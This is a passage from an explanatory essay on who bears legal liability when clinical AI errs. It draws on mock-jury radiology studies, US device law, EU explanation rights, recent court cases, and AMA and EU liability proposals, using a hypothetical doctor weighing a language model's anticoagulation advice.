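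Bernstein suspects that many people think of AI as magic that never makes mistakes, and that learning its error rate corrects this. That explains why disclosing the error rate helped radiologists who had overruled a correct warning. It explains less well why disclosure also helped when the AI had missed the bleed. In that case, participants saw the false omission rate, which is the share of scans cleared by the AI that are abnormal. Perhaps a low rate persuaded them that a bleed the AI missed must have been hard to see.

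In March 2026 the same group published another experiment in *Nature Health*, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The 282 participants again considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and the AI flagged the scan in both versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag, and missed the bleed each time. Nearly 75 percent of participants found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist read it twice.

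Unlike the first radiologist, the second read the scan twice and formed a view before seeing the AI's result. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Participants may just have rewarded the extra effort, even though it didn't help this patient. Still, the result gives Parker a legal reason, besides the medical ones, to write down a view before reading the model's answer and to look at the case again afterwards.

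Bettelheim notes that doctors may not have time for this. They may instead protect themselves by ordering another test whenever the AI flags something. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to go along with the AI because overruling it and being wrong will count against them. Unneeded follow-up then causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises health costs for everyone.

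### From image readers to language models

The AI in these mock trials read images and produced a flag that the scan later showed was right. Parker's model produces an argument about a treatment, and there may be no single right answer to check it against. Several differences between the two kinds of AI could change how a jury sees the case, and they don't all favor the same side.

A written argument gives the patient's lawyer better material. If Parker had chosen monitoring and the clot had grown, the lawyer could read aloud the model's warning that untreated clots can kill, which a jury might find more damning than a colored box on a scan. But Parker could rebut the warning by explaining that the death rate covers lung clots in general and that this patient had bled before, whereas a radiologist can say little about a bare flag except that it looked wrong.

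An error rate for the model's advice would also be harder to produce. Companies that sell image readers can measure how often their software misses a bleed on a fixed set of scans. No such figure exists for the model's advice on patients with small clots and a history of bleeding, so Parker might lack the kind of evidence that helped the radiologists. The model could also give the patient's expert a different answer at trial, which might show the jury how unreliable it is or confuse them.

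In either case, the outcome may depend on which records the hospital has kept. Some hospitals store AI findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. With a language model, the useful record would be the whole conversation, because a leading question from Parker could have produced the recommendation. MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk* advises doctors to document whether they considered the AI's input, whether they overrode it and why. Parker would need only two sentences, one saying that the model recommended the full dose without accounting for the size of the clot, and one saying that the patient preferred monitoring after hearing the risks of both options. Writing a long note only to impress a jury would take time from the patient.

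Researchers could test these guesses by showing mock jurors the same treatment decision and varying whether the model gave a bare recommendation, a sound argument or an argument with a visible flaw. If jurors judged Parker more harshly for rejecting a flawed argument than for rejecting a bare recommendation, doctors would have good reason to fear being held liable for overruling a fluent model.

### Laws that require reasons

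US device law makes reasons matter before anyone comes to harm. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software falls outside that definition if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
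3. It supports a health professional by offering recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The radiology tools in the mock trials fail the first condition, so they are devices no matter how well they explain their outputs. A language model could be exempt if it reads the written report of the 75-year-old's scan, but not if it reads the scan itself.

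Whether the exemption applies to Parker's model then depends largely on the fourth condition. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show the patient information it used and point out what was missing. The agency doubts that a clinician making an urgent decision has time to review the basis for the software's recommendation.

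A chain of thought can't supply all of this, since it doesn't tell Parker how the model performed in tests. The "basis" of a recommendation could mean whatever produced it or the evidence that would justify it. A chain of thought often fails to reveal the first, because the stated reasoning may not be faithful. It could provide much of the second if it included real references and correct patient facts. The second meaning fits the purpose of the condition better, because a doctor who can check the evidence doesn't have to rely on the software. But the chain of thought would also have to include the evidence against its conclusion. For example, Parker can't independently review an argument for the full dose if it leaves out the size of the clot.

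The exemption also affects who is likely to pay. A company that relies on it in effect claims that doctors can check the software's recommendations, and it could repeat that claim in court against a doctor who didn't. The American Medical Association has adopted a policy that decision support should give physicians information they can understand and evaluate, and it wants standards for attributing evidence. Such standards would help doctors check a model's advice, but would also make it harder for them to justify not checking it.

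The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives patients a direct right to ask for meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions that significantly affect them. The rule covers decisions made solely by automated means, which seems to exclude anything Parker signs. But in a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A hospital whose doctors approve whatever a model recommends could face the same argument.

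In a second credit case, the court held in 2025 that the person can demand an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough. This is close to a demand for faithfulness, because even a readable chain of thought would fail if it described medical reasoning that had no influence on the result.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers listed uses, including emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare. It doesn't cover ordinary treatment advice or AI that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. If a listed system had sent the 75-year-old to the back of the queue, the hospital would have to explain how. A chain of thought might help the hospital describe the main elements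 of that decision, but it couldn't show whether the staff had simply accepted the result.

### Developers in court

If Parker met the standard of care and the fault lay in the model, the patient would want to sue the company that made it. As of 2020, courts seemed reluctant to hold the developers of healthcare AI liable, according to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland.

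*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death suit, decided in Alabama in 2023, over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer in this case also escaped liability, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That agreement was between businesses, and the patient had no say in it. If other courts follow the decision, a company could avoid liability to patients by including a similar clause in its contract with their hospital.

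Drug and device makers have a comparable defense in the learned intermediary rule, which most US states follow. A manufacturer normally has to warn the people its product could harm. For a prescription drug, it can meet that duty by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can pass on what matters. The maker of Parker's anticoagulant can therefore warn the doctor about the risk of bleeding instead of warning the 75-year-old directly.

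A language model company could argue that it warned Parker in the same way, with an on-screen notice that the model makes mistakes. But the rule is based on the assumption that a warning gives the doctor usable information. A drug label lists which patients bleed more often and what dose suits damaged kidneys, while "Check important information" doesn't help Parker identify which recommendations are likely to be wrong. The company would have a better defense if it had warned that the model tends to overlook the size of a clot, and a patient could reasonably argue that the company should have tested for this. The rule also applies only to claims of failure to warn, so it wouldn't protect a company against a claim that the model's design was defective.

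US courts have not settled whether such software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in its output. The ruling was preliminary, and the distinction is hard to apply in medicine. A false statement about patients with small clots is part of the output, but the company's failure to make the model cite its sources looks like a design choice.

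Organizations that deploy a chatbot can also be liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A hospital that offered patients a chatbot would be in a similar position. Parker's hospital instead offers the model to doctors. It could be liable, as Parker's employer, for Parker's negligence, or for its own negligence in choosing and monitoring the model.

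Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the United States are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. The Florida ruling fits that description, but the Alabama decision doesn't. With so few medical cases, it is too early to identify a trend in malpractice law.

### Who would pay under the new proposals

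Doctors want legislatures to act before the courts do. In an October 2026 brief, the American Medical Association assigned separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organizations. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the association's argument that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they don't control much of its development and deployment. The brief also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. These clauses make one party cover another's legal costs and damages. If Parker's hospital had signed one in the company's favor, the hospital could have to pay for a fault in the model even if the patient successfully sued the company.

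In November the association went further and called for federal and state laws to shield physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. Bettelheim reports that it wants claims to go instead to manufacturers and vendors, and to hospitals, insurers and others that require doctors to use a particular product. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. In one of its examples, a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to verify the inputs.

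That example supports a shield for errors that doctors can't detect, but not for Parker, who could have checked the kidney tests and the bleeding history. Much would depend on the words "as intended". If the company's instructions told doctors to verify every recommendation, a doctor who hadn't done so wouldn't have used the product as intended and would lose the shield. If legislators ignored such instructions, the shield might protect a doctor who had read only the model's last line.

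The association also has to reconcile the shield with its other demands. In a framework published in August, it insisted that doctors remain central to care and can't be replaced, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). A critic could say that doctors want to keep the authority and hand over the liability. The best reply is that authority over a treatment doesn't give a doctor control over the product. It is fair to hold Parker liable for ignoring the patient's history, but not for a hidden fault in the model. The October brief fits that reply better than a broad shield does, because it divides responsibility among all three parties.

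Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should monitor their systems' performance, because flaws in a "black box" are hard to spot from outside. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, has urged the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Both positions have some merit, but together they could leave nobody watching for error patterns visible only across many hospitals. Doctors in Europe are also divided over legal liability. In a European Society of Radiology survey reported in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 percent expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm from AI, while another 41 percent favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

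The main danger for patients is that the defenses together could leave no one liable. A shield could block the claim against Parker, while a license like the one in Alabama blocked the claim against the company. The 75-year-old would then pay the costs of the bleed, even if everyone agreed that the recommendation was defective. To protect both doctors and patients, a legislature would have to make sure that someone else was liable and insured before the shield took effect.

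A model state bill from the Cicero Institute, a US policy group, would license companies to provide care through AI, in some cases without a human supervising each patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). A provider–patient relationship would exist when a patient relied on such a service. That relationship normally brings a duty of care, so the patient could presumably sue the company for malpractice much as they would sue a doctor.

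This would give the patient a clear defendant, but the licensing is lax. A company would first get a two-year provisional license and would keep it if its performance matched that of a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state failed to decide on an application within 90 days, the company would get the provisional license automatically, based on its own sworn statement. The bill would also do little for Parker's patient, because Parker made the decision and the model only gave advice. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

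The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. If Parker worked in France, the patient could sue the model's developer without showing that Parker or the developer had breached a duty of care.

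Several of its rules address problems seen in the Alabama case and the chatbot warnings. A company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. A court can order it to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented a plausible claim. If technical complexity makes a defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the patient only has to show that it is likely. The court must then presume it, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. The company also can't reduce what it owes the patient because Parker made a mistake as well, but national law may let it recover part of the money from Parker or the hospital.

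A patient would still face the problem the Florida judge noticed, because information as such isn't a product under the directive. In 2021 the Court of Justice applied the older product liability rules to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could compare its model's false claim about similar patients to the horseradish column. The patient could reply that a newspaper only carries advice someone else wrote, whereas the model generated this claim from the patient's own data, as the company sold it to do. The patient's argument seems stronger, but no court has ruled on it yet.
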